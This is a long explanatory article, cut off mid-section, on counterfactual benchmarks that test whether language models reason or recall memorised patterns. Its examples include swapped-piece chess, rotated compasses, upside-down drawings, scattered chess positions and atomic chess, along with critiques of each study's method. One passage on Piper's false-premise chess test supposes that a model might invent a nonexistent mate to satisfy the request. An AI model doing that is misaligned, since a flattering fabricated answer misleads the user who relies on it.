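The compass task puts the model in the middle of a room with three objects, each on a different side, and asks for their coordinates. In the default version, east is (1, 0) and north is (0, −1), because the vertical coordinate in computer graphics usually increases down the screen. One sample prompt describes a kitchen with a coffee machine on the north side, a microwave on the south side and a fridge on the west side. If the room is 500 units square, the coffee machine belongs near (250, 0) and the fridge near (0, 250). A rotated version defines north as (−1, 0) and west as (0, 1). The coffee machine then belongs near (0, 250), where the fridge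 was, and the fridge near (250, 500).

The six changed compasses were one with north and south swapped, one with east and west swapped, three rotations and one random rearrangement. Each model worked through 100 rooms and got credit for a room only if it got all three objects right. Wu and colleagues put the chance level at 16.7 per cent. For the comprehension check, the model had to list the coordinates of the four directions.

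In the drawing task, the model wrote computer code to draw one of 100 familiar objects, such as a house, a penguin or a cake. In the changed versions, it had to draw the object flipped upside down or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. The model was told not to use commands that rotate a picture, because it could otherwise draw the object upright and add one line of code to rotate it. The researchers turned the changed drawings back before four people judged whether each one matched its object and was the right way up. For the comprehension check, the model also had to draw a line at the top of the picture, and this line should flip or turn with the object. PaLM-2 was not tested on this task because the programs were too long for it.

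### What the models scored

These are the percentages with the step-by-step prompt. The comprehension check is in brackets.

| Task and version | Chance | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, usual set-up | 50 | 87.8 (100) | 60.2 (92) | 60.2 (77) | 48.5 (50) |
| Chess, swapped | 50 | 53.6 (100) | 48.9 (93) | 50.4 (100) | 51.2 (23) |
| Compass, default | 16.7 | 98 (100) | 82 (98) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) |
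| North and south swapped | 16.7 | 71 (100) | 66 (89) | 50 (100) | 95 (100) |
| East and west swapped | 16.7 | 23 (100) | 36 (88) | 71 (100) | 80 (100) |
| Rotated 90° | 16.7 | 24 (100) | 27 (83) | 30 (100) | 38 (100) |
| Rotated 180° | 16.7 | 9 (100) | 29 (78) | 49 (100) | 91 (100) |
| Rotated 270° | 16.7 | 13 (100) | 22 (94) | 11 (100) | 38 (59) |
| Random rearrangement | 16.7 | 13 (100) | 22 (92) | 39 (91) | 54 (100) |
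| Drawing, upright | – | 86 (100) | 46 (99) | 34 (99) | – |
| Drawing, upside down | – | 51 (99) | 7 (62) | 15 (90) | – |
| Drawing, turned 90° | – | 47 (87) | 5 (43) | 30 (99) | – |
| Drawing, turned 180° | – | 52 (87) | 8 (46) | 12 (54) | – |

Only GPT-4 played chess well enough on the usual board for its score to drop much. It named the new starting squares perfectly, but its score fell from 87.8 per cent on the usual board to 53.6 per cent on the swapped one. Guessing on 400 yes-or-no questions would give between 45 and 55 per cent about 95 times in 100, so the second score is no better than chance. PaLM-2 was already at chance on the usual board, so the lack of a gap between its two scores is meaningless.

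A score near 50 per cent could mean that GPT-4 was guessing or, depending on how Wu and colleagues wrote the openings, that it ignored the swap. Their default sample, "1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5", is legal. The changed sample, "1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5", uses the same squares but renames the pieces to match the swap. It is illegal after the swap because a knight can't move from f1 to e2, and illegal in ordinary chess because no knight stands on the f-file. If they wrote all the openings this way, a model that ignored the swap would reject most of them, whether or not they were legal after the swap, and score about 50 per cent. A count of GPT-4's "no" answers would help distinguish guessing from ignoring the swap, but the published totals don't include one.

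The compass scores are easier to interpret because a 180-degree rotation reverses every direction. A model that kept to the familiar compass would put every object on the wrong side of the room. GPT-4 got 9 per cent of the rooms right, which is below chance and suggests that the familiar directions were influencing its answers. But it placed 36 per cent of the individual objects correctly, which it could not have done by using the familiar directions every time. Its answers look like a mixture of the familiar and rotated directions.

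GPT-4 scored highest of the four models on the default compass but lowest on average across the six changed versions, at about 26 per cent, compared with 34 for GPT-3.5, 42 for Claude and 66 for PaLM-2. PaLM-2 did well whenever north and south stayed on the vertical axis, even if one or both axes were reversed, but its score dropped to 38 per cent when a quarter turn exchanged the axes. This suggests it could change the sign of a coordinate more reliably than it could swap the axes.

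Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step did not help it with most of the changed compasses. The prompt raised its score on the default compass from 79 to 98 per cent but lowered its score on the randomly rearranged one from 34 to 13. In chess, it added 14 points on the usual board and fewer than 4 on the board with swapped pieces. In these two tasks, the prompt mostly improved GPT-4's performance on the familiar version, which widened the gap between the familiar and changed versions.

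In the drawing task, GPT-4's score fell much more for objects with an obvious right way up, such as a house, than for objects that look much the same at any angle. After a quarter turn, it fell from 93 to 21 per cent for the first group and from 76 to 70 per cent for the second. Much of the loss therefore came from failing to turn the object. GPT-4 sometimes moved the line at the top of the picture correctly but left the house or penguin standing upright. In other cases, such as the cake and the unicorn, the drawing itself became cruder. Some of GPT-3.5's drop was a failure of programming, since the share of its programs that were valid code fell from 99 per cent for upright drawings to 62 per cent for upside-down ones.

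### Common changes and close ones

Some changed rules are already familiar, so Wu and colleagues compared changes that appear often in text with changes that appear rarely. Models usually did better on the common ones, most clearly in addition. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while bases 9 and 11 are rare. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in base 8 and 63 per cent in base 16, but only 23 per cent in base 9 and 38 per cent in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, so in this task how common a base was mattered more than how close it was to base 10.

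They give the same explanation for the compass with north and south swapped, on which GPT-4 scored 71 per cent. The swap makes north point up the vertical axis, as it does in several widely used plotting programs and on most graphs drawn at school. The result for the east-west swap supports this explanation. That swap also reverses one pair of directions and leaves the other alone, yet GPT-4 scored only 23 per cent on it. Claude is an exception, scoring 50 per cent on the north-south swap and 71 per cent on the east-west swap. PaLM-2 did better with north and south swapped than with the default compass, so the swapped version may have been the more familiar one for that model.

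Similarity to the default mattered more for musical instruments. Models generally got worse at finding chords as Wu and colleagues moved a guitar or ukulele further from its standard tuning. The exception was drop D, a popular guitar tuning, on which GPT-4 did better than on any other altered tuning.

These results make it harder to treat a single gap as a measure of pattern completion. A small gap may mean that the model has a general method, or that the tester chose a change the model had often seen. Testers can distinguish these explanations by trying several changes of the same size that differ in how common they are, as with the two compass swaps.

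Scores in the default and changed worlds also tended to rise and fall together. GPT-4 was less accurate on longer sums in every base, and it handled the same kinds of guitar chord best in both standard and altered tunings. Across most tasks, models with higher default scores also had higher changed scores. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary test scores still have some value, and that reasoning and reciting are ends of a scale and can occur in the same answer. The sums show both, since accuracy fell from 98 to 83 per cent in base 10 and from 57 to 9 per cent in base 11 as the numbers went from two digits to four. A shared procedure would produce some loss in both bases, while the much slower decline in base 10 suggests memorised results.

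The compass task is an exception to this pattern, because the best model on the default version did worst on the others. Wu and colleagues compare this result with "inverse scaling", others' finding that larger models can do worse when a task contradicts their training text, because they follow that text more closely. This explanation remains a guess, because there were only four models and they differ in training data as well as size.

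### The limits Wu and colleagues set out

Their argument needs the two versions of a task to be equally hard, and they accept that this isn't always so. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. A change can also add steps to a calculation, which lowers scores even if the model makes no more errors per step. They tried to choose changes that keep the difficulty similar, but they doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. A musician asked for the fourth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. A model that does this has a harder task than in the usual key, but they argue that needing the extra step would itself show that the model had learned the tune in only one key.

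Translating a changed question into the familiar one can also raise a score if the translation is easy, because the model can then solve the familiar question from memory and translate the answer back. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason their tests may overestimate general ability. They prevented it in the drawing task by forbidding rotation commands, but found no good way to prevent it in the logic task, where a model could replace an odd word with the usual one. The compass task also allows it, since a model could place the objects with the ordinary compass and then rotate the room. The low scores suggest that GPT-4 rarely managed this. Swapped chess has no such shortcut, because renaming the pieces does not turn the new starting position into the old one.

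The changed versions might also be in the training data. The web probably has upside-down drawings of houses, along with the code that made them. Wu and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but say it would make the real gap larger than the one they measured.

They also concede that the comprehension checks are imperfect. If a model fails some of them, it is unclear how much of its drop on the main task comes from misunderstanding the rule. They reply that many of the drops are too large for misunderstanding to explain, and that the checks are small tasks themselves, so a model may fail one despite understanding the rule. This reply is convincing for GPT-4, which passed nearly all the checks, but not for PaLM-2 on chess, where it scored 23 per cent on the swapped check, or for GPT-3.5 on rotated drawings.

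The checks also differ in difficulty. In chess, the prompt states that knights and bishops have swapped places, and the model needs a little reasoning to work out their squares. In the compass task, the model has to give the coordinates of north, south, east and west, which are already in the prompt. It could pass by copying them, so GPT-4's perfect score is weak evidence that it understood the new compass. A stronger check would require the coordinates of a single object, such as a lamp on the north wall.

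Another objection is that people might also do worse under strange rules. Wu and colleagues agree that this might happen when time is short, but expect people to recover with enough time to think and revise. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they manage on a given occasion. They also cite research suggesting that people reason with causal models of the world that they can change at will, and add that language models need not aim to imitate people.

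This reply is a hypothesis, because the study tested no people. It also raises the question of whether the models had enough time, since a language model does more computation when it writes more text. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues put up to 16 worked examples of addition in GPT-4's prompt. Its score rose from 39 to 88 per cent in base 9 and from 57 to 87 per cent in base 11, against nearly 100 per cent in base 10. They stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. More strikingly, much of the gap disappeared without any change to the model's weights. GPT-4 could follow the procedure far more often than its first scores suggested, but describing the rule was not enough to make it do so reliably.

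### Did the gap close in newer models?

No one appears to have repeated the chess, compass and drawing tasks on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so nobody knows whether these gaps have closed. The evidence from related tests is mixed.

The clearest later case of a large gap comes from small models tested on altered mathematics. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, on competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers and plays a large part in building reasoning models. They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite some of the test problems, replacing a real mathematical rule in each with a false one. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 74.8 per cent on the ordinary problems and 41.2 per cent on the altered ones, while one with 3 billion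 fell from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent.

In one altered problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, so 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20, not 14. The model still calculated in the usual order, an error that would be expected if it were completing familiar patterns. Chen and colleagues had three doctoral students check 50 of the altered problems, and the students judged about 93 per cent unambiguous and 95 per cent solvable. Faulty questions can therefore explain only a small part of the 34-point fall.

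The result still supports only narrow conclusions. The altered problems came from only part of the ordinary set, so the two scores don't cover matching questions. There is also no score on the altered problems from before the training, so the study can't show whether or how reinforcement learning changed the gap. Both models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2025, let alone those of late 2026.

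Faulty questions can affect results much more in other tests. *GSM-Symbolic*, a well-known study of school mathematics, reported that scores collapsed when researchers altered the questions, for instance by adding details meant to be irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Scores collapsed again on the first study's altered questions, but they fell far less once the author removed those in which a reader might reasonably think the added detail mattered. Anyone who repeats the tasks of Wu and colleagues would need to check the questions in a similar way, and could start with the chess prompts, which describe the swap in slightly garbled terms.

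Newer models have improved at ordinary compass questions. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) asked models which direction something lies in, with eight possible answers, so chance accuracy was 12.5 per cent. The four best were all reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, though none was completely reliable. Accuracy also changed with details that should make no difference, such as whether the person in the question was walking or travelling some other way. The study did not change the compass, so it does not show whether models have improved at the counterfactual version.

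*Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) comes closer to the rotated compass. Some of its questions use fixed compass directions on a grid, and others use left, right and forward from the point of view of someone who keeps turning. Models did worse on the second kind. Larger models often worked out the new heading correctly but didn't use it in the next step, so they gave coordinates that would be right for someone facing the standard way. GPT-4 similarly listed the rotated compass directions perfectly and then placed the objects wrongly. The rule here is ordinary, however, because everyone's left changes when they turn around.

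The best way to test whether long written reasoning helps a model apply a changed rule is to run the same model with and without it. *CTE-Bench* (2026), which asks models to predict how simulated software behaves after a change to its rules, includes a small trial that does this. DeepSeek V4-Flash was tested on 37 steps at which a delayed effect of the change appeared. It correctly predicted 54.1 per cent of them with its reasoning mode off and 78.4 per cent with it on. That is a gain of only nine correct answers, and the researchers call the trial preliminary.

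Tests with pictures of altered chessboards give a weaker hint of the same kind. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed models the starting position of chess, or of the Chinese game xiangqi, with one piece missing or replaced, and asked them to count the pieces. Three models that reason before answering, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored above 26 per cent, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored below 10 per cent. These models differ in many other ways, including how well they process images, and even the better scores are poor for a counting task.

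The step-by-step prompt used in 2023 often made GPT-4 worse on a changed compass, while the reasoning mode used in 2026 made DeepSeek's model better at a changed program. The tasks share only a changed rule, so these results don't show that training models to reason has fixed the problem. A rerun with newer models would settle the question for these three tasks, and it would be easy because Wu and colleagues released their questions, code and the models' answers. But newer models may have trained on that material, so the test would need freshly generated openings and rooms, and preferably a different swap of pieces, such as rooks with bishops.

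## Ordinary chess in unfamiliar form

Swapping pieces or joining the edges of the board changes a rule and also produces positions that rarely appear in print. A model that then plays an illegal move may have misapplied the new rule, or it may play illegal moves in any position unlike those in its training data. A tester can separate these explanations by keeping the rules of chess and changing only the position or its presentation. This gives the error rate to expect before any rule changes.

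### From book openings to scattered pieces

Leonard Pleiss, Maximilian Schiffer and Robert von Weizsäcker graded positions by familiarity for *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They made three sets of 500:

- Common positions come from openings, and each occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games by strong players.
- Unplayed positions result from ten random legal moves by each side, and none is in the database.
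- Scattered positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. The side that is not to move must not be in check.

Each model got the position in FEN and had to give the best move and a short reason, without tools. Stockfish then measured the centipawn loss, which is how much the move worsened the player's position in hundredths of a pawn:

loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1000)

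An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves, with the average loss in brackets.

| Model | Common | Unplayed | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 (648) | 82.4 (893) | 95.8 (989) |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 (175) | 28.0 (514) | 67.6 (849) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 (56) | 21.0 (441) | 65.0 (838) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 (9) | 0 (70) | 12.4 (287) |
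| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 (14) | 8.2 (207) | 51.6 (729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2 (35) | 17.0 (434) | 72.0 (830) |

Losses rose for every model as the positions became less familiar. Even when Pleiss and colleagues excluded illegal moves, the GPT models without extra reasoning did no better in scattered positions than a program that picks legal moves at random. In common positions, GPT-5 lost about a quarter as much as that program.

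In one scattered position, White was in check. GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured with a knight, but both moves left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 got out of check, but its move gave up a winning position.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. Finding a good move may be harder in a strange position, but the rules are the same in every position, so a player who has mastered them should slow down without breaking them more often. The researchers did not test people, but they cite an experiment in which chess players looked for checks on boards with unfamiliar symbols and made errors less than 1 per cent of the time. That experiment changed the symbols and used a much simpler task.

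Besides differing in familiarity, the scattered positions contain far more checks than the others. The side to move is in check in 54 per cent of them, compared with 3.4 per cent of unplayed positions and 0.4 per cent of common ones. A player in check has few legal moves, so a careless choice is much more likely to be illegal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning played illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of the scattered positions with a check and in 0.9 per cent of those without one, or about two of 230. Almost all its illegal moves in scattered positions therefore came when it was in check. The weaker settings also struggled in positions without a check, where GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7 per cent in unplayed positions to 51.7 per cent in scattered ones.

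Claude's score in scattered positions partly reflects the test setup. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, which was ample for the short structured reply they requested. In 200 of the 500 scattered positions, Claude began reasoning in prose and hit the limit, and they counted a cut-off answer with no legal move as illegal. Among the other 300 answers, 54 per cent were illegal, but this figure could be too low if Claude wrote at length mainly when the position was difficult.

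### What extra reasoning changed

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77 per cent in common positions, 85 per cent in unplayed ones and 65 per cent in scattered ones. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. They point out that the ratio of the average loss in scattered positions to that in common ones rose from 16 with minimal reasoning to 25 with moderate reasoning. They also calculate that each 1,000 tokens of output reduced the loss by 22.5 per cent in common positions but only 3.8 per cent in scattered ones.

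Neither figure supports the conclusion well. The ratio grew because the loss in common positions fell to about a tenth of a pawn, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio. The gain per token depends heavily on how much the model writes. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each scattered position and 3,400 on each common one. Even if it had played the scattered positions perfectly, removing all of the loss, the gain would have been only 5.9 per cent per 1,000 tokens.

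Their finding that progress is slowing has a similar weakness. In scattered positions, the average loss fell by 9 per cent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6 per cent from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the second comparison uses GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss was about a third of GPT-4o's.

The unplayed positions are the most useful control for a test with a changed rule, because they look like the middle of a real game but a model is unlikely to have seen them. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning played illegal moves in 21 per cent of them, so a similar rate in toroidal chess would not be evidence that it had trouble with the joined edges. With moderate reasoning it played no illegal moves, so illegal moves in toroidal chess would be much stronger evidence of such trouble.

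### Which changes preserve a position's value

Another control is to show the model the same position in two equivalent forms. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because the two answers should agree. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call their version the Geometric Stability Framework. They asked six models to evaluate positions in centipawns, then rotated or mirrored the board, reversed the colours or described the position in words, and asked again.

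The method works only if the change really leaves the value alone, and the rules of chess allow fewer such changes than the shape of the board suggests:

- **Rotation** is safe only without pawns and castling rights. Pawns move in one direction, so after a half turn White's pawns would start next to their promotion row. On a board without pawns or castling rights, quarter turns are safe too, because every other piece moves the same way along rows and columns.
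- **Left-right mirroring** is safe with pawns but not with castling rights. It moves the white king from e1 to d1, and ordinary chess has no castling from d1.
- **Colour reversal** is always safe if the tester also turns the board upside down row by row, so that row 1 becomes row 8. A score from White's point of view must then change sign, so +25 becomes −25.

Song and colleagues correctly used pawnless positions for rotation. For mirroring, they swapped the FEN letters for kingside and queenside castling, which doesn't solve the problem of the king on d1. They also left the en passant square unchanged, although it should move with the pawns. Their description of colour reversal covers the pieces, the side to move and the castling rights, but doesn't mention flipping the rows. Without that flip, black pawns on their starting squares would become white pawns one step from promotion, and the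 position's value could change completely.

The next table gives the average difference between the two evaluations, in centipawns. The last two columns show the average difference from Stockfish's evaluation and the percentage of illegal positions that each model rejected in a separate test.

| Model | Rotation | Mirror | Colours | Words | Error against Stockfish | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
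| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 196 | 199 | 62 | 330 | 79.4 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 95 | 368 | 36 | 394 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 235 | 254 | 121 | 443 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 747 | 777 | 261 | 595 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2531 | 181 | 217 | 48 | 362 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1047 | 517 | 786 | 476 | 736 | 55.6 |

GPT-5.1 had the second-smallest error against Stockfish but by far the largest change under rotation. Song and colleagues conclude that it had memorized the usual positions, square by square, and could not recognize them when the board was rotated. But a mirrored board also puts the pieces on unfamiliar squares, and GPT-5.1 had the second-best score on that test. An explanation based on memorized squares needs to account for both results.

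All six models did worst on rotation, the only test limited to pawnless positions. These are often endgames that one side can force a win in, and a forced win has no natural value in centipawns. A model might write 500 for a won ending and 10,000 for the same ending after a turn. Both scores would mean that the same side is winning, but they would differ by 9,500, and about one such pair in four would be enough to produce an average difference of 2,531. Song and colleagues also counted pairs that differed by more than 300 centipawns, finding 1,544 for GPT-5.1 and 552 for DeepSeek Chat. So a few extreme pairs can't explain GPT-5.1's result, but this count still treats two different numbers for the same win as an inconsistency. To isolate the effect of rotation, a tester could give the model the same pawnless position twice without turning it and count how often the two answers disagree about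 who is winning.

In Song and colleagues' main example of failure, White could capture Black's queen for nothing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the position +8,500. After colour reversal it gave a score of −30,000, which they describe as a collapse from victory to defeat. But if they reversed the colours correctly, Black should now be winning, so a negative score from White's point of view is right and only its size is inconsistent.

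Agreement alone also doesn't show accuracy, since a model that answered 0 every time would be perfectly stable. The errors against Stockfish were large. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong by more than three pawns on average, roughly the value of a knight.

(A fifth test used pairs of positions one move apart, and its scoring contradicts its design. The researchers selected pairs whose true values differed widely, then counted similar evaluations as a success. The table leaves it out.)

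### The effect of notation

The small differences in the "Words" column suggest that the models understood a position equally well in FEN and in prose. But a sample description in Song and colleagues' paper ends with "evaluation slightly favors White". If other descriptions contained evaluations like this, a model could have taken its answer from the text without working out where any piece stood.

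Pleiss and colleagues tested whether notation affected the results by having each model give its move both in the usual form, such as e4, and as a pair of squares, such as e2e4. For the three GPT models without extra reasoning, the notation changed the overall share of illegal moves by four to six percentage points, up for GPT-3.5 and down for the other two. In both notations, illegal moves became more common as the positions became less familiar.

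They did not vary the notation of the question, which may matter more. A common piece of FEN such as `pppppppp` may take very few tokens, while a random row such as `1nP2q1k` may break into many small fragments, so a model could misread the board before it applies any rule. Pleiss and colleagues reply that depending on familiar strings is itself a form of memorization. That may be so, but it would be a problem with reading chess positions, and a test of a new rule would have the same problem if it used the same notation.

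### Questions with false premises

Some changes to the rules of chess cancel out, so the game stays the same. Abhijit Mahabal tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with such changes. The economist Gary Smith reported the conversation, and Gelman's blog post *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) reproduces parts of it.

Mahabal proposed a game in which the knights and bishops swap both their starting squares, as in the test by Wu and colleagues, and their ways of moving. The piece next to each rook therefore still moves like a knight, and only its name has changed. OpenAI's o1 wrote that the new game "adds a fresh layer of complexity". At the suggestion of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Mahabal then asked it to imagine that someone had also resculpted the knights and bishops to look like each other. This restores ordinary chess, even in appearance. After 28 seconds of reasoning,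 o1 wrote 1,406 words about the game, treating its dynamics as unfamiliar.

Smith himself tried a simpler game, tic-tac-toe on a grid turned 90 degrees to the right. The rotation makes no difference to the game, but the chatbot did not say so plainly. When Smith asked which rotation would be harder for experts, it recommended turning the grid to the left.

Each of these tests was a single conversation, so they show that the models could miss an equivalence, but not how often they did. The wording also encouraged the mistake. Mahabal asked for strategy recommendations, which implies that the game needs new ones, and a model trained to be helpful might go along with that. Nobody asked the models directly whether the game was different from ordinary chess. A correct answer would have shown that the model could detect the equivalence but had not volunteered it.

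Readers of the blog tried newer models, again in single conversations. One reported that GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode spotted the chess trick immediately. Another found that the fast version of Gemini 3 failed, while the reasoning version corrected the mistake. That reader noted that the puzzle was online by then, so a newer model might have found or remembered the answer. A third reader put the tic-tac-toe question to Gemini 3 Pro, which replied that rotating the board once before the start leaves the game unchanged, but rotating it after every move would not.

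In her private test, the journalist Kelsey Piper deliberately used a false premise, presenting a complicated chess position with the words "mate in one" when no such mate existed. According to *Question the Premise* (2025), the first model to pass was OpenAI's o4-mini-high in April 2025, after about seven minutes of reasoning. The account describes only one pass and doesn't give the number of trials for that model or for those that failed.

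Piper designed the test to find out whether a model would question what it had been told. A model might fail because it lacked chess skill, or because it found no mate and invented one to satisfy the request. A pass is ambiguous too, since a model that always denied there was a mate would pass this test but be wrong about positions that do have a mate in one. A better test would mix positions that contain a mate with similar ones that don't, and ask whether a mate exists.

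The illegal positions in the Geometric Stability Framework test the same willingness to object on a larger scale. Song and colleagues asked models to evaluate 500 impossible positions, such as boards with touching kings or pawns on the first row. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96 per cent of them, and DeepSeek Chat rejected 44 per cent. Gemini's evaluations of legal positions were among the worst, so recognizing a broken rule and judging a position are evidently separate abilities. However, Song and colleagues don't report how often the models wrongly rejected legal positions, so part of Gemini's score could come from a general tendency to refuse.

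### High scores from a puzzle specialist

Solvers of standard chess puzzles are also told that a winning move exists, but here it is true. Because these puzzles are plentiful and a program can mark them, developers often use them to show that a model understands chess. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tested whether solving puzzles shows such understanding by building KinGPT, a language model with only 25 million weights that learned only which move is best in a given position.

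The strongest version of KinGPT was trained on about 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles on the chess site Lichess. Tang tested it on 600 positions from 300 new puzzles, which required checkmate in one, two or three moves. KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6 per cent of the positions. ChessGPT, which has 3 billion weights and was trained on games, puzzles and writing about chess, found one in 27.9 per cent. Even with ten attempts at each position, it reached only 58.7 per cent.

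KinGPT also scored 70.3 per cent on 20 types of puzzle, compared with a published 53.6 per cent for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model designed to explain its moves as well as find them. This comparison is less exact because C1-4B's test puzzles were not public and Tang had to use others of the same types.

Tang attributes the high scores of chess-trained models largely to pattern matching. The experiment shows that a model can do well on puzzles without being able to explain a move or discuss anything else, but it doesn't show how ChessGPT or C1-4B finds its answers. KinGPT must have learned something that carries over from one puzzle to another, rather than just stored solutions, because Tang removed every test position from its training data.

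It is less clear how far that knowledge extends. A version of KinGPT trained only on positions from computer games found 2.2 per cent of the correct moves on the same puzzles and produced legal moves only 28.3 per cent of the time. Tang takes this as a sign that the type of training position matters greatly. But this version had only 54,681 positions to learn from, less than 1/240 of the number the puzzle versions had, so the amount of data could explain the result just as well. A more direct test would be to give the best version of KinGPT the scattered positions used by Pleiss and colleagues, much as other researchers have tested small chess-playing transformers on unusual boards.

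Tang's results also show how easily a change of prompt can alter a score. In one experiment, the prompt stated how many moves away checkmate was. This raised OpenLLaMA's share of legal moves from 5.5 to 20 per cent and lowered RedPajama's from 19.3 to 3.1 per cent. Both are general models with 3 billion weights. ChessGPT's developers had reported that such a hint raised its accuracy from 26.5 to 71.4 per cent, but on Tang's puzzles it gained less than three percentage points.

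Feedback made a bigger difference. When a program flagged illegal moves, listed the legal ones and let RedPajama try again, up to ten attempts, the model produced a legal move in 95.3 per cent of positions. With ten attempts but no feedback, the figure was 50.8 per cent. Comparisons between ordinary chess and a variant therefore need to use the same prompt, number of attempts and feedback for both.

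### Current scores on new puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reduces the advantage of a specialist by using 100 positions that appear nowhere else. A program played six random moves for each side, and Stockfish then continued the game at a randomly chosen strength. Epoch AI kept positions with a single best move that the player had missed, unless that move was an obvious capture. A model gets the position in FEN, with up to a million tokens for its answer, and scores only if it gives the best move.

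When the benchmark launched in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40 per cent. The best score has since risen to 83 per cent, according to *GPT-5.2*, an Epoch AI page that compares models across benchmarks. The model GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scores 48 per cent, and an Anthropic model from November 2025 scores 14 per cent. Epoch AI released a second version of the test in October 2026, so the launch figure is not exactly comparable with the later ones.

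The second version also fixed the test setup, after an outside audit found that several Claude configurations often used up their tokens without submitting a move. Models now get a prompt to continue if an answer is cut short, and must give their best move at once if their token budget runs out.

Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75 per cent right, and the others scored between 40 and 50 per cent. AI models averaged 5.4 percentage points less on these puzzles than on the full set, so the players' puzzles were slightly harder. The leading model is therefore about level with the best of these players, though 20 puzzles are too few for a precise comparison.

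## Atomic chess, where captures explode

In atomic chess, every capture causes an explosion that removes the capturing piece, the captured piece and most of the pieces around them. The game keeps the board, pieces, starting position and notation of ordinary chess and changes only what follows from a move, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the starting position by swapping the knights and bishops. A tester can therefore show a model one position, ask for the best move under each set of rules and compare the answers. Ryan Co and Karthik Konuganti did this in 2026 with two leading language models, and both played considerably worse under the atomic rules.

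### The rules

According to *Atomic*, Lichess' rules page for the game, the explosion covers the captured piece's square and the eight squares around it. It removes everything there, from both sides, except pawns that took no part in the capture. A player wins by exploding the enemy king or by ordinary checkmate. Exploding your own king is illegal, so you may not capture a piece next to your king, and a king can never capture.

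The players' guide *Rules of atomic* adds that a player in check may ignore it if they can explode the enemy king on that move. The two kings may also stand next to each other, and while they do, neither can be in check, because capturing one would explode both.

The new rule therefore also changes which positions are checkmate. Chess.com's guide *Atomic Chess* shows a position in which White would have checkmate on Black's back row in ordinary chess. In atomic chess, Black's bishop takes the pawn on g2, and Black wins because the explosion destroys the white king.

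### A capture that wins a rook and loses the game

Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on d3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h3. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a3, a bishop on b6 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's move. In FEN, the position is:

`6k1/5ppp/1b6/8/8/r2Q3P/5PP1/6K1 w - - 0 1`

In ordinary chess, White should play Qxa3 (the x marks a capture). Nothing protects the rook, so Black cannot recapture, and White is left with a queen against a bishop.

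In atomic chess, Qxa3 removes the queen together with the rook. Black then plays Bxf2, and White loses because the explosion on f2 removes the white king on g1.

White could have won the atomic game with Qxh7, because the explosion on h7 would have destroyed the black king on g8. In ordinary chess Qxh7 is one of the worst moves, because the king takes the queen and White gets only a pawn in return. The best ordinary chess move here loses immediately in atomic chess.

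If the black rook stands on f1 instead of a3, it gives check. In ordinary chess White can take it with the king or the queen, but the atomic rules forbid both captures. White's only legal moves are to step the king to h2 or to ignore the check and win with Qxh7.

### Choosing positions where the rules disagree

Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 Lichess positions, half from ordinary chess games and half from atomic ones. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* is one of four short papers they wrote about the experiment for workshops at ICML, a machine learning conference held in July 2026.

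They kept a position only if the best move in ordinary chess was a severe blunder in atomic chess, as Qxa3 is above. A model that ignored the explosions would therefore do badly.

The size of the conflict can vary. Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, call it "variant divergence" and treat it as a setting that makes the test harder or easier. In symbols, let W_r(p, m) be the player's chance of winning after move m in position p under rules r, and let s(p) be the best move in ordinary chess. The divergence is then the chance of winning that s(p) throws away in atomic chess:

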